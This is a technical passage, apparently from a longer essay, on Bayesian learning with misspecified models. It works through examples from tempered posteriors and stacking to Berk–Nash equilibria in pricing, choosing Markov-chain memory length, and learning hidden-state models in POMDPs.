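$$Y=0.1\,(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)+\text{noise}$$

Each candidate model uses the first $p$ variables, for some $p$ from 0 to 50, and assumes the noise has the same variance everywhere. In a control experiment, this assumption was true. In the main experiment, a coin toss made about half the data points "easy", with $Y$ and all the variables exactly zero. The other points had twice the noise variance of the control, so that the overall variance was the same. A robot's log might look like this if the robot received no commands and stood still half the time.

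The easy points agree exactly with the true relationship, and the model with four variables is still the best on the list in both KL divergence and squared error. On the control data, the posterior concentrated on that model and predicted well. On the data with easy points, it gave more weight to much larger models, and its expected squared error over roughly the first 100 observations averaged about three times the best achievable. It was also overconfident, since the errors it predicted were smaller than the actual errors.

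The posterior eventually recovered, but it took much longer with candidates of up to 100 variables than with up to 50. On the control data, the extra candidates made no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as strong evidence that the posterior would never recover with infinitely many candidates. They did not prove it for regression, though Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved it for a more artificial classification problem.

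This happens because an average of many models can predict differently from any one of them. The large models fit curves that wiggle in different ways but all pass close to zero at the easy points. Their average therefore predicts those points very confidently, and gains more log-likelihood there than it loses by predicting badly elsewhere. After about 90 observations, its log-likelihood was more than 30 units above that of the best single model. If the model class and prior were right, a lead that large would have a probability below $e^{-30}$, or about one in 10 trillion.

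The posterior was therefore doing well as measured by log-likelihood. Someone who cared only about that measure would have no reason to change the posterior, but someone who needed accurate predictions of $Y$ would. A controller's reward is a third measure, and it may rank models differently from both log-likelihood and the accuracy of predictions of $Y$.

The example is extreme, and Grünwald and van Ommen call it "evilly chosen". The effect is smaller if the easy points vary a little, and with one standard prior it appeared only when the share of easy points increased. Other model selection methods, including several kinds of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data. The experiments show that a mild-looking error in the noise model can make a posterior fail, but they do not measure how often this happens in real data.

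### Slowing the posterior down

An obvious repair is to let the data count for less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$:

$$p_\eta(\theta\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\theta)^{\eta}\,p(\theta)$$

With $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta=0$ the learner never changes its mind.

In some cases it is easy to see what power the likelihood should be raised to. Suppose an unbiased balance gives noisy readings, and a learner asks whether its bias is positive or negative. If the learner knows the size of the noise, it gives one answer a posterior probability above 95% in 10% of datasets, however large the datasets are. If it assumes that the noise has only a third of its true standard deviation, it does so in 58% of datasets. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/9 corrects this mistake exactly.

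For the two coins, raising the likelihood to a fixed power $\eta$ only delays the posterior's concentration on one model. After 10,000 flips, setting $\eta=0.1$ lowers the chance that one model has over 95% of the posterior from 94% to 47%. After a million flips with the same $\eta$, the chance is back to 94%.

Miller and Dunson (2015) give another reason for tempering in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*. Their coarsened posterior uses the probability that a model would produce data *close* to those observed, rather than the probability of the exact data, so small departures from the model matter less. If closeness is measured by relative entropy (KL divergence), raising the likelihood to a fractional power gives approximately the same posterior.

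The power can also shrink as data accumulate. If it is $100/n$, the data never count for more than 100 observations, and a lead of 100 heads after 10,000 flips gives the 0.6 coin a posterior probability of only 60%. But a learner with a correct model also stops becoming more certain. In the original chain, its uncertainty about the slip probability would level off at about 0.04 instead of falling to 0.004 after 10,000 steps.

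Grünwald and van Ommen's repair, SafeBayes, uses the data to choose the power to which the likelihood is raised. It tries a range of powers, from 1 down to 1/256 in the main experiment. For each power, it predicts each observation using the tempered posterior from the earlier ones and adds up the losses. It then picks the power with the lowest total loss.

The ordinary Bayesian score is the negative logarithm of the average prediction, $-\log\mathbb{E}[P_\theta(x)]$. SafeBayes averages the negative logarithms, $\mathbb{E}[-\log P_\theta(x)]$, which is the expected loss from drawing one model at random and predicting with it. With the two coins at even odds, the average prediction has a loss of 0.693 per flip, while a randomly drawn coin has an expected loss of 0.714, the same as either model on its own. Averaging bad models into a good prediction therefore does not improve the SafeBayes score,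 and a posterior scores well only if the individual models in it do.

In the regression with easy points, SafeBayes chose powers well below 1 and quickly found models of about the right size. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment to reach the same error, as expected when half of them contain almost no information. In the main experiment, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was correct. Choosing the power by maximising the marginal likelihood failed, because the same averaging that caused the problem also raises the marginal likelihood. The convergence proof for SafeBayes assumes that no observation can favour one model over another by more than a fixed factor, but these regressions violate that assumption.

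Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, compared SafeBayes with three other ways to set the power. They checked whether regions containing 95% of the posterior included the best-fit parameters in 95% of simulated datasets. When misspecification was mild, all four methods usually did well. In a linear regression whose noise varied strongly with one of the inputs, only a method by Syring and Martin reached 95%. It resamples the data many times and adjusts the power until the regions cover the original estimate 95% of the time. Its success is not surprising, because it was designed for this test. It also requires computing the posterior many times.

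All four methods failed in the more severe cases of another problem, estimating how much a patient's measurements must improve before the patient notices. The model assumed the wrong curve for the probability of noticing, and even in the mildest case, coverage got worse as the sample grew. A power mainly changes the posterior's width, and widening a narrow posterior around the wrong value does little to improve it. On the altered chain, for example, any positive power leaves the best-fit slip probability at 0.2. Wu and Martin did better by replacing the likelihood with a loss that counted misclassified patients. With the power set by Syring and Martin's method, their regions reached 95% coverage at every sample size they tried.

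### Weights chosen for prediction

Stacking gives up the idea that a model's weight is the probability that the model is true. It leaves out each observation in turn, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing observation. It then chooses the weights $w_k$, which add up to 1, to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_k w_k\,p(x_i\mid D_{-i},M_k)$$

where $D_{-i}$ is the data without observation $i$. If 5,050 of 10,000 flips are heads, stacking gives the 0.6 coin a weight of 52.5% and the 0.4 coin 47.5%. The combined prediction is 50.5% heads, close to the truth, whereas the posterior has all but abandoned one of the coins.

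Yao and colleagues tested stacking on data from a bell curve centred at 3.4. The candidates were eight bell curves of the correct width, centred at the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging settles on the curve at 3, whose KL divergence from the truth is 0.08. A mixture of 60% of the curve at 3 and 40% of the curve at 4 reduces the divergence to about 0.01. In the simulations, stacking predicted better than averaging except when there were very few observations.

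Stacking is also unaffected by duplicates. When Yao and colleagues added more copies of the curve at 4, Bayesian averaging gave that curve more weight and predicted worse, because each copy received its own share of the prior. This matters for any learner that generates its candidates automatically, since many candidates may be near-copies.

The benefit of stacking depends on whether a mixture can make predictions that no single model can. In the altered chain, each model assumes one slip probability for all states, so any mixture of them also predicts the same slip probability in every state, and no set of weights brings the divergence below 0.106. In the experiment by Bhide and colleagues, stacking spread the weight over two or three models in each task but predicted about as well as Bayesian averaging. With only ten test counties per task, the experiment could have missed a small difference.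 Yao and colleagues also found that stacking was unstable on small samples and that its leave-one-out estimates were poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

When planning ahead, an agent also cannot update stacked weights by Bayes' rule to work out what it would learn from an action, because the weights describe a good mix of predictions rather than a belief about which model holds permanently.

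### Cold posteriors in deep Q-learning

Tempering with a power below 1 makes a posterior less certain, but *Priors Matter* found that a reinforcement learner did better with a *more* certain posterior. The agents used Q-learning with a neural network (deep Q-learning) and kept a posterior over the network's parameters instead of over models of the environment. The experimenters raised the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power $1/T$. A temperature $T$ below 1 sharpens the posterior, and at $T=0$ only the most probable parameters remain.

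A temperature of $T=1$ should be best if the prior and likelihood are right. In four simplified Atari games, lower temperatures gave higher scores, even in the game for which the experimenters had tuned the agent at $T=1$. Researchers had already seen this "cold posterior effect" in image classification and similar tasks. It is more surprising in an agent that explores by posterior sampling, because a colder posterior should make it explore too little. Yet even in Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration, an ensemble of networks trained at $T=0$ did better than the full posterior.

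The prior was part of the cause. Like most earlier work, the original agent used a Gaussian prior over network weights, but the weights of networks trained on 18 other tasks had many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. Switching to a Laplace prior, which has heavier tails, improved the scores at $T=1$ with no further tuning. A prior learned from the trained networks improved them again and almost closed the gap between $T=1$ and $T=0$ in three of the four games.

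The likelihood was also wrong. It assumed that errors in the network's value estimates, measured against the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, follow a bell curve, but statistical tests rejected this in all 19 environments. The experimenters then gave the agent an error distribution taken from an already trained agent in the same game. The cold posterior effect disappeared in three games, where $T=1$ now beat $T=0$, but scores fell well below those of agents with only the improved prior. In the fourth game, the agent learned nothing. The distribution's sharp peak probably made training difficult, and the distribution described the errors at the end of learning, not the much larger ones at the start.

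The right correction therefore depends on what is wrong. A learner that underestimates the noise needs a power below 1, while these agents, with badly chosen priors, did better with a power above 1. *Priors Matter* also cites a 2024 proof that, under certain conditions, tempering does not affect predictions in large samples. But a reinforcement learner starts with very little data, and its early posterior influences which data it collects next.

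## What happens when the agent's own actions produce the data?

A reinforcement learner influences its own data because its actions determine which states it visits, whereas a learner watching coin flips has no influence on how the coins land. The best-fit model depends on which states the data come from, so it depends on the agent's policy, which in turn depends on the model.

In the altered chain, actions slip most often in the fourth state. An agent that always advances spends about 11% of its steps there, so a single slip probability of 0.157 fits its data best. An agent that tries to stay at the start and advances from every other state spends about 5% of its steps in the fourth state, and its best-fit value is 0.125.

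This feedback can help. The learner that got most of its data from the fourth state estimated a slip probability of 0.45 and stayed at the start. If it keeps updating on its own experience, its estimate falls because it now seldom visits the fourth state. Once the new data amount to about 12% of the old, the estimate drops below 0.415 and the learner starts to advance. The estimate then approaches 0.157, where advancing is still the best plan.

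### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Always advancing produces data that lead to a slip estimate of 0.157, and that estimate makes always advancing look best. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, call such a combination of policy and estimate a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The name refers to Berk's theorem about misspecified posteriors and to the Nash equilibrium of game theory.

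Let $m(s,a)$ be the share of steps on which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The misfit of model $\theta$ is its KL divergence from the truth, averaged over those steps:

$$K(m,\theta)=\sum_{s,a}m(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^\star(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

A policy $\pi$ and a distribution $m$ form an equilibrium if there is a belief $b$ over models that satisfies three conditions:

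1. The policy $\pi$ is optimal in the averaged model $P_b$, with the belief held fixed.
2. The belief $b$ gives weight only to models that minimise $K(m,\theta)$.
3. The distribution $m$ is stationary, meaning that it reproduces itself from one step to the next when the agent follows $\pi$ in the true environment.

An equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the model class meets some mild conditions, although the policy may have to randomise. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to infinite state and action spaces, which many economic applications need.

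If the class contains the true model and the agent's data identify it, the equilibrium policies are the optimal ones. But the data cover only the actions the agent takes, so it can hold a false belief about an untried action even when its class contains the true model.

One example by Esponda and Pouzo concerns a worker who does not realise that people tend to lose their jobs when new ones are scarce. Good and bad periods are equally likely and occur at random. Nobody loses a job in a good period, but 20% of employed workers do in a bad one. A worker without a job gets an offer with probability 0.9 in a good period and 0.1 in a bad one. Wages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The worker knows all this except the chance of an offer, which they assume is the same in every period.

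The worker learns about this chance only while out of work. The worker gets an offer 50% of the time, the true average, after turning down a job, but only 10% of the time after losing one. The worker's estimate would therefore be 50% if they rejected every offer and about 36% if they accepted every offer. In equilibrium, the worker estimates the chance at about 40% and accepts any wage above 0.41, but the optimal rule is to accept only wages above 0.46.

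A wrong model can also be harmless in equilibrium. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) develops the idea for decisions without a changing state. One of its examples is a person who faces tax rates that rise with income but believes that the marginal rate is constant. Suppose the tax on an income $z$ is $z^2/200$, and the effort of earning $z$ costs another $z^2/200$. The best income is 50, where the average tax rate is 25% and the marginal rate is 50%. A person who assumes that tax is a fixed percentage of income learns the average rate, underestimates the tax on extra work, and earns about 67. Income minus tax and effort then falls from 25 to about 22. A person who fits a straight line with a free intercept also has a wrong model, but learns the correct marginal rate and earns exactly 50.

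*Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025) gives another case where misspecification is harmless. In a process where each value depends on the previous one, an agent that wrongly assumes bell-shaped noise can still learn the correct strength of that dependence. The paper also derives an upper bound on how much reward an agent can lose in equilibrium because of misspecification.

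Esponda and Pouzo show that if a sufficiently impatient Bayesian agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium. This can fail for patient agents, because the equilibrium policy treats the belief as fixed, while a patient agent takes its future learning into account. In one of their examples, an agent can take a safe payoff of 2/3 or pay 1/3 for the option to invest later. At even odds the later investment looks profitable, but by the time the agent can make it, it will have learned that the investment pays nothing. With almost no discounting, an agent that holds its belief fixed values the option at about 1.17, while one that anticipates its own learning values it at 1/3 and takes the safe payoff. The safe choice is then a stable outcome of learning but not an equilibrium. The result holds for patient agents only if they eventually expect no further experience to change their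 belief.

The agent's behaviour may never settle. The outcome depends on whether the data from each action support the model that led the agent to take it.

### Two wrong models and two actions

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* fully analyzes posterior sampling in the simplest case, where the agent has two candidate models, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and two actions. The agent draws a new model in every period, and neither candidate has to be true.

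If both models have the same best action, the agent takes it every time. Its data then come from a fixed source, and the posterior moves towards the model that better fits the results of that one action. The agent never tries the other action, even if that action is better.

Now suppose action 1 is best under $M_1$ and action 2 is best under $M_2$. The log-odds of $M_1$ against $M_2$ still change on average by a difference of KL divergences, but that difference now depends on the action. After action $a$, this average change, or drift, is

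$$\Delta_a=\mathrm{KL}(P^\star_a\,\|\,P_{2,a})-\mathrm{KL}(P^\star_a\,\|\,P_{1,a})$$

where $P^\star_a$ is the true distribution of the reward after action $a$, and $P_{1,a}$ and $P_{2,a}$ are the models' predictions. The drift is positive if $M_1$ fits the results of that action better. If the agent gives $M_1$ probability $p$, it takes action 1 with probability $p$, so the expected change in the log-odds is

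$$p\,\Delta_1+(1-p)\,\Delta_2$$

Neither action can produce an average drift against a true model, but if both models are false, the two drifts can have any combination of signs.

| Drift after action 1 | Drift after action 2 | Regime | Long-run belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Uniform dominance | Certainty in $M_1$ |
| Negative | Negative | Uniform dominance | Certainty in $M_2$ |
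| Positive | Negative | Self-confirming | Certainty in one model, decided partly by chance |
| Negative | Positive | Self-defeating | No convergence |

In the self-confirming regime, when a model gains weight, the agent more often takes the action that is best under that model, and the results support the model further. The tipping point is the belief at which the expected change is zero, $p=-\Delta_2/(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)$. Beliefs tend to move away from this point in either direction until the agent is almost certain of one model. Both outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria.

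In the self-defeating regime, the agent instead collects more data against a model as that model gains weight. The log-odds therefore tend to return to the balance point from either side, and this pull does not weaken as data accumulate. The probability of $M_1$ keeps fluctuating between 0 and 1, with stable long-run frequencies, and the agent keeps taking both actions.

### A firm that misjudges its customers

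The paper applies this to a firm that learns about demand while setting prices. At price $x$ the firm sells $\omega^\star-\beta x$ units on average, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. It has the wrong value $\hat\beta$ for the slope $\beta$, which measures how strongly customers react to price, and considers two possible intercepts, $\omega_H$ and $\omega_L$. There are no costs, so the best price for an intercept $\omega$ is $\omega/(2\hat\beta)$. The drift in favour of the high intercept at price $x$ is

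$$\Delta_x=(\omega_H-\omega_L)\left(\omega^\star-\frac{\omega_H+\omega_L}{2}+(\hat\beta-\beta)\,x\right)$$

Suppose the firm thinks the slope is 1 when it is 2. Its candidate intercepts are 12 and 8, and the true intercept is 15. The best price is 6 under the high-intercept model and 4 under the low-intercept model. At a price of 6, the models predict sales of 6 and 2, but actual sales average 3, so the low-intercept model fits better and the drift is −4. At a price of 4, the models predict sales of 8 and 4, but actual sales average 7, so the high-intercept model fits better and the drift is +4. Each model is off by 3 units at its own best price and by 1 unit at the other model's best price.

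The firm therefore never settles on one price. Starting from even odds, one period at a price of 6 typically shifts the odds by a factor of about 55 towards the low-intercept model. The firm then almost always charges 4, and the next sales figure usually moves the odds back towards even. The two models are in symmetric positions, so in the long run the firm charges each price half the time. It earns 28 per period at a price of 4 and 18 at a price of 6, so on average it earns 5 less per period than if it always charged 4. If demand were noisier, the odds would swing more slowly, but the average loss would be the same.

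Demand never changes in this example. The price changes come entirely from the firm's learning, though an outside observer might conclude that demand was unstable.

In the reverse case, the firm thinks the slope is 2 when it is really 1. Its candidate intercepts are 24 and 16, and the true intercept is still 15. The best prices under the models are again 6 and 4, but the drifts are now +8 and −8. At each price, the model that led to that price is off by 3 units and the other by 5, so each model fits better than the other when the firm acts on it, even though both fit badly.

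This firm locks into one price, usually very quickly. From even odds, a single sales figure typically shifts the odds by a factor of about 3,000 towards the model the firm has just used, although about one time in six noise shifts them towards the other model. By symmetry, the firm is equally likely to end up at either price. It earns 54 per period at the high price and 44 at the low one, so if it locks into the low price, it loses 10 per period forever.

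(The paper's appendix uses the formula for the tipping point as the probability that the first model wins. The two agree in this symmetric case, but in general the probability depends on the agent's initial belief, as the paper's own theorem states.)

More generally, a firm that underestimates its customers' sensitivity to price may cycle between the two prices, and one that overestimates it may lock into one of them. Either firm may instead end up in the uniform-dominance regime if one intercept fits better at both prices.

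### When the better-fitting model wins

Under uniform dominance, one model fits better whatever the agent does, and the posterior concentrates on that model. This looks like the safe case. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* gives an average regret of zero for this regime in its summary of the two-action results.

This is correct only if the best action under the dominant model is also the better action in reality. The summary assumes this by using "action 1" for both, but a model can fit better and still lead to the worse action. A more general formula in the paper's appendix also covers that case.

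The pricing problem contains such cases. If the true intercept for the first firm is 17 instead, the drifts become +4 at the high price and +12 at the low one, so the firm becomes certain of the high-intercept model and charges 6. That model is off by only 1 unit at each price, while its rival is off by 3 at the high price and 5 at the low one. But the firm earns 30 per period at a price of 6, and would earn 36 at the price of 4 it would charge under the rival model, even though that model fits worse at both prices.

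| Perceived and true slope | True intercept | Drift at price 6 | Drift at price 4 | Long-run price | Average loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 13 | −12 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 15 | −4 | +4 | Switches forever | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 17 | +4 | +12 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 and 1 | 15 | +8 | −8 | 6 or 4, by chance | 0 or 10 |

The first firm's posterior settles on the high price whenever the true intercept is above 16, but that price earns more only when the intercept is above 20. If the intercept is between 16 and 20, the firm becomes certain of the better-fitting model and charges the worse price. Neither chance nor the choice of prior affects this long-run outcome.

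### Behaviour that never settles

An agent can cycle without posterior sampling. Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a misspecified model of demand can keep changing its price forever. Esponda and Pouzo analyse a similar case, in which a firm can charge 2 or 10 and sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The firm assumes that demand is a straight line with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between 3 and 3.5. The line through both true points has an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4, so the firm's model excludes it.

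If the firm always charges 2, an intercept of 40 and a slope of 3 fit its data perfectly. But that line predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for revenue of 100 instead of 68, so the firm raises its price. It then sells only about 2 units, and after enough periods of low sales it returns to the lower price. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the firm charges 10 in one period out of 36. This endless switching costs the firm only about 1.3 per period compared with always charging 2.

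*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* explains how such an agent can follow a mixed policy without ever choosing at random. After enough time, its posterior is always concentrated on models that fit almost as well as the best one, given how often it has taken each action so far. The action frequencies can converge even if the actions do not.

In a simple example, an agent presses one of two buttons, and a lamp then shows red or green. The left button wins if the lamp shows green, but pressing it makes the lamp show red three times out of four. The right button works the same way with the colours swapped. The agent believes that the colour does not depend on the button. The more often it presses left, the more common red seems and the better the right button looks. It therefore keeps switching, and the share of left presses approaches one half. The agent then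 expects to win half the time but wins only a quarter of the time, although it has no regret because both buttons win equally often.

With three actions, even the frequencies can cycle. In another example from the paper, data from the first action make the second look best, data from the second make the third look best, and data from the third make the first look best. The agent cycles through the three actions forever. Each run of a single action has to change an average over the agent's entire past, so the runs get longer and longer. Someone who watched for a limited time could easily mistake a long run for convergence.

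### Does more exploration help?

Exploration is the standard remedy for lock-in when the model class contains the true model, because an agent that keeps trying every action will eventually see results that distinguish the true model from the others. If every model in the class is false, exploration changes the mix of data the agent sees, and therefore which model fits best.

Suppose the second pricing firm usually charges the best price under its averaged model, but picks one of the two prices at random in a share $\varepsilon$ of periods. When it favours the high-intercept model, it charges 6 with probability $1-\varepsilon/2$, so the expected drift is

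$$8\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)-8\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=8(1-\varepsilon)$$

This is positive for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, and the same calculation for the low-intercept model gives $-8(1-\varepsilon)$, so exploration slows the lock-in but does not prevent it. For the first firm, the drifts are $-4(1-\varepsilon)$ and $+4(1-\varepsilon)$, so it keeps cycling and, by symmetry, still loses 5 per period. When $\varepsilon=1$, the data no longer depend on beliefs, and the average drift is zero, as with the two wrong coins.

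When the drifts are unequal, exploration can remove one of the two possible lock-ins. If the second firm's true intercept is 15.8 instead of 15, the drifts are +14.4 at the high price and −1.6 at the low one. Choosing the price at random in more than 20% of periods makes it impossible to get stuck on the low-intercept model, which helps because the high price earns 58.8 per period and the low one 47.2.

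If the true intercept is 14.2, the drifts are +1.6 and −14.4, and the same amount of exploration has the opposite effect. It prevents the firm from settling on the high-intercept model, although the high price still earns more (49.2 against 40.8). Without exploration, the firm might have settled on the better price. Exploration moves beliefs towards the model that fits a more even mixture of data, and that model does not necessarily lead to the better action.

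Exploration is still useful for finding out which actions yield high reward. But in these examples the firm interprets all its data through its two models. It could compare the average revenue it earned at each price, but the posterior doesn't directly use that comparison.

### Larger model classes

With more than two models, *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* tracks the log-odds of each model against a common reference model. Each action has an expected effect, or drift, on each of these log-odds, and the overall drift is the average across actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. If no set of action frequencies makes all the overall drifts zero at once, beliefs move towards a smaller group of models, and the same analysis applies to that group. If some set does, all the models may survive indefinitely, but only if beliefs tend to return to the point where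 the drifts balance.

An agent can therefore eliminate eight of ten models and cycle between the remaining two forever. The paper's equations also allow more irregular behaviour. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they leave some cases undecided.

The paper also calculates how likely a balance point is if the drifts are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. With $m$ models, the probability is $2^{1-m}$, or 1 in 512 for ten models. Real drifts are not independent, because similar models make similar errors, but the calculation still suggests that a posterior over many models will usually end up concentrated on a few of them.

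A continuous range of models can stop the cycling. Suppose the first pricing firm considers every possible intercept but still assumes a slope of 1 when the true slope is 2, and can charge any price. At price $x$ its sales average $15-2x$, so its best-fit intercept is $15-x$, and the best price for that intercept is $(15-x)/2$. This equals the price the firm is already charging only when $x=5$, which gives an intercept of 10. The firm settles there and earns 25 per period, which is more than the average of 23 it earned while cycling between two models but less than the 28 it would earn at a price of 4.

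If the firm can charge only 4 or 6, its belief still settles on an intercept of 10, at which it expects either price to earn 24. But it keeps charging each price half the time and earns an average of 23, as before.

When the firm can choose any price, its sales forecasts are correct on average once it has settled on one. At a price of 5, it expects to sell 5 units and on average sells 5. Only a different price could expose the error in the slope, but a firm that has ruled out every other slope would attribute any surprise to the intercept.

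## Can a posterior reveal that there is hidden state?

The pricing firm could not learn how strongly its customers reacted to price, because every model it considered had the same wrong slope. An agent that considers only fully observed MDPs has a similar problem with hidden state. Its posterior can converge on an unknown constant, such as which model is true, but cannot track a variable that keeps changing.

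In the device with the hidden charge, waiting charges the device and pushing collects a reward if it is charged. In a memoryless model, every push has the same unknown probability of producing a reward. If the agent starts with a uniform prior on that probability and $k$ of its first $n$ pushes have produced rewards, it predicts that the next one will do so with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This prediction depends only on the totals, not on the order of the results. After 5,000 rewards in 10,000 pushes, one more reward raises the prediction by only 0.00005, while the true probability keeps jumping between 0 and 1.

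### Ten pushes

Now add a model with one step of memory. It has two unknown payoff rates, one for pushes that follow a wait and one for pushes that follow another push, each with a uniform prior. Suppose the agent has pushed ten times. Five pushes followed a wait, and all of them paid. Five followed a push, and none paid. The marginal likelihoods of the two models are

$$\int_0^1 p^5(1-p)^5\,dp=\frac{1}{2772}\quad\text{(memoryless)},\qquad \int_0^1 p^5\,dp\int_0^1(1-p)^5\,dp=\frac{1}{36}\quad\text{(memory)}$$

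The data therefore favour the model with memory by 77 to 1, even after the penalty for its extra parameter. Under this model, the next push now has a 6/7 chance of earning a reward after a wait and a 1/7 chance after a push. Under the memoryless model, the chance is 1/2 in both cases.

Other records give very different odds:

| Pushes after a wait | Pushes after a push | Odds of memory against no memory |
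|---|---|---|
| 5, all paid | 5, none paid | 77 to 1 |
| 10, all paid | 10, none paid | 32,000 to 1 |
| 5, all paid | 90, none paid | 10 million to 1 |
| 5, of which 3 paid | 5, of which 2 paid | 1 to 1.3 |
| None | 10, none paid | 1 to 1 |
| 10, all paid | None | 1 to 1 |

An agent that waits only five times in 100 steps soon has overwhelming evidence of memory, even though the same kind of data misled the memoryless learner into pushing forever. But if the agent always pushes, both models learn a single rate from the same results, so they predict equally well and the odds between them never change. The same is true for the human operator's log, in which every push followed a wait.

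But an agent that gives both models some weight would not keep pushing for long. After ten pushes in a row without a reward, it expects another push to earn one with probability 1/12. It expects a push after a wait to earn one with probability 0.29, the average of 1/2 from the model with memory and 1/12 from the memoryless model. Waiting and then pushing therefore looks better, even counting the extra step. Including the model with memory thus gives the agent a reason to collect the data that would support that model.

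The odds compare only these two models. If the five paid pushes all came before the five unpaid ones, the device might have broken halfway through. A model with one payoff rate before the break and another after it would fit the record just as well as the model with memory. Waiting once more and then pushing would help tell these two explanations apart, but only if the agent has a model in which devices break.

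### Choosing a length of memory

The same calculation works for longer memories. In *Inferring Markov Chains*, Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler apply it to sequences of symbols without actions. A Markov chain of order $k$ predicts the next symbol from the previous $k$, with separate unknown probabilities for each possible string of $k$ symbols. Strelioff and colleagues compare orders 1 to 4 on three sources of 0s and 1s, using the average counts each source would produce instead of random samples.

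In one data source, a 0 never follows another 0, so one step of memory (order 1) is enough. With equal prior weights, the posterior settled on order 1, although it could favour a longer memory when there were fewer than about 100 symbols.

Another source produces 1s only in blocks of even length, with 0s between the blocks. Two hidden states can generate it, but no finite window can predict it perfectly, because a window containing only 1s doesn't show whether the current block has had an odd or an even number of them so far. A window of four symbols contains only 1s a quarter of the time, and a window of ten about 3%. As the data increased, the posterior moved to longer memories, putting more weight on even orders than odd ones, until it reached order 4, the longest available. On the third source, which also has two hidden states, the favoured order also rose steadily, but it took much more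 data.

Strelioff and colleagues conclude that if the favoured order keeps rising, the source is probably outside the class or depends on events very far back. This warning sign is useful because the posterior probabilities themselves never provide one. But seeing it takes a lot of data, and a learner that stopped early would report the order it had reached.

Long windows also need a lot of data, as they do in Q-learning. *Bayesian analysis of variable-order, reversible Markov chains* (2011) describes chains that use a longer history only in certain contexts and merge contexts that give the same predictions. This helps when a long history matters in only a few contexts, but not with the blocks of 1s, where the relevant history can be arbitrarily long.

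### Learning the rules of a hidden state

A model with an explicit hidden state can retain one fact indefinitely without storing everything that happened since. *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) extended Bayes-adaptive planning to such models. The agent knows which hidden states are possible but has to learn the probabilities of moving between them and of each observation they produce. Its belief covers both the current state and these probabilities, so when planning it can weigh collecting reward against learning about either.

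An agent that observes the full state can learn transition probabilities by counting transitions, but when some of the state is hidden, it does not know which transition to count. The exact solution keeps a separate set of counts for every possible sequence of hidden states, weighted by the probability of that sequence. With $|S|$ hidden states, this requires up to $|S|^{t+1}$ sets of counts after $t$ steps. For the device's two states, that is up to about two billion after 30 steps.

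In *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*, Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011) give ways to approximate this belief, such as keeping only the most probable entries. They tested this method on a simulated robot that collects valuable rocks but has to learn how accurate its rock sensor is at each distance. With only 16 entries, the robot did as well after 50 episodes as one that was given the sensor's accuracy. With a prior that was far too confident in the sensor, this took about 80 episodes.

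Ross and colleagues warn that the agent may settle on an incorrect model if it starts with vague priors and cannot observe its rewards. Many combinations of hidden transitions and observation probabilities can explain the same observations equally well, and some of them predict the wrong rewards. On the device, the payoffs are the only observations that vary, so without them the agent would have nothing to learn from. If the agent observes rewards and includes them in its updates, it learns a model equivalent to the true one for choosing actions.

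Counts also become impractical in large problems. *BADDr* (Katt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with neural networks. Each entry in the belief pairs a possible hidden state with networks that predict the next state and observation. Randomly switching off parts of a network (dropout) produces varied predictions, which serve as a rough posterior. After each step, the method slightly adjusts each entry's networks to fit the transition that entry implies.

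This adjustment matters because a computer can track only a limited number of models, and the true one will usually not be among them even if the prior covers it. Reweighting a fixed set by Bayes' rule then concentrates the weight on whichever model is least wrong. Katt and colleagues tested this on the tiger problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and an agent can listen before opening one. Reweighting 128 fixed models worked about as well as BADDr did with eight adjustable ones. In a driving task with nine lanes, a table-based method would have needed $10^{13}$ entries and ran out of memory, while BADDr, using networks with 512 nodes, learned to drive almost as well as a planner with the true model.

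BADDr did worse than the tables on a task where a plane has to avoid an obstacle. The designers knew some of the task's probabilities well and others badly, and an ensemble of networks could not easily represent this difference in confidence. BADDr must also be given the reward function and the set of possible hidden states in advance. If the real device could also be faulty, a model class whose only hidden variable is the charge would be misspecified again.

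### An unlimited number of hidden states

The infinite POMDP removes the limit on the number of states. *Bayesian Nonparametric Methods for Partially-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Doshi-Velez, Pfau and colleagues, 2012) uses a prior in which the environment has infinitely many hidden states, most of them visited very rarely.

The prior works like repeatedly breaking a stick. The first state gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of what is left, and so on. If all fractions are equally likely, the average shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the first ten states together average 99.9%. A state's share sets how likely it is overall to be the next state, and the transition probabilities out of each state vary around these shares. Finite data can involve only finitely many states, so the agent works out probabilities only for the states it seems to have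 visited. When planning, the agent uses one catch-all state to represent the rest.

In a corridor with six positions, where only the two ends looked different, the agent at first treated the whole middle as one state. It later separated the positions, because their number determines how long it takes to reach the goal. In a similar corridor with parallel upper and lower branches, it never distinguished the branches, because that would not have improved its predictions.

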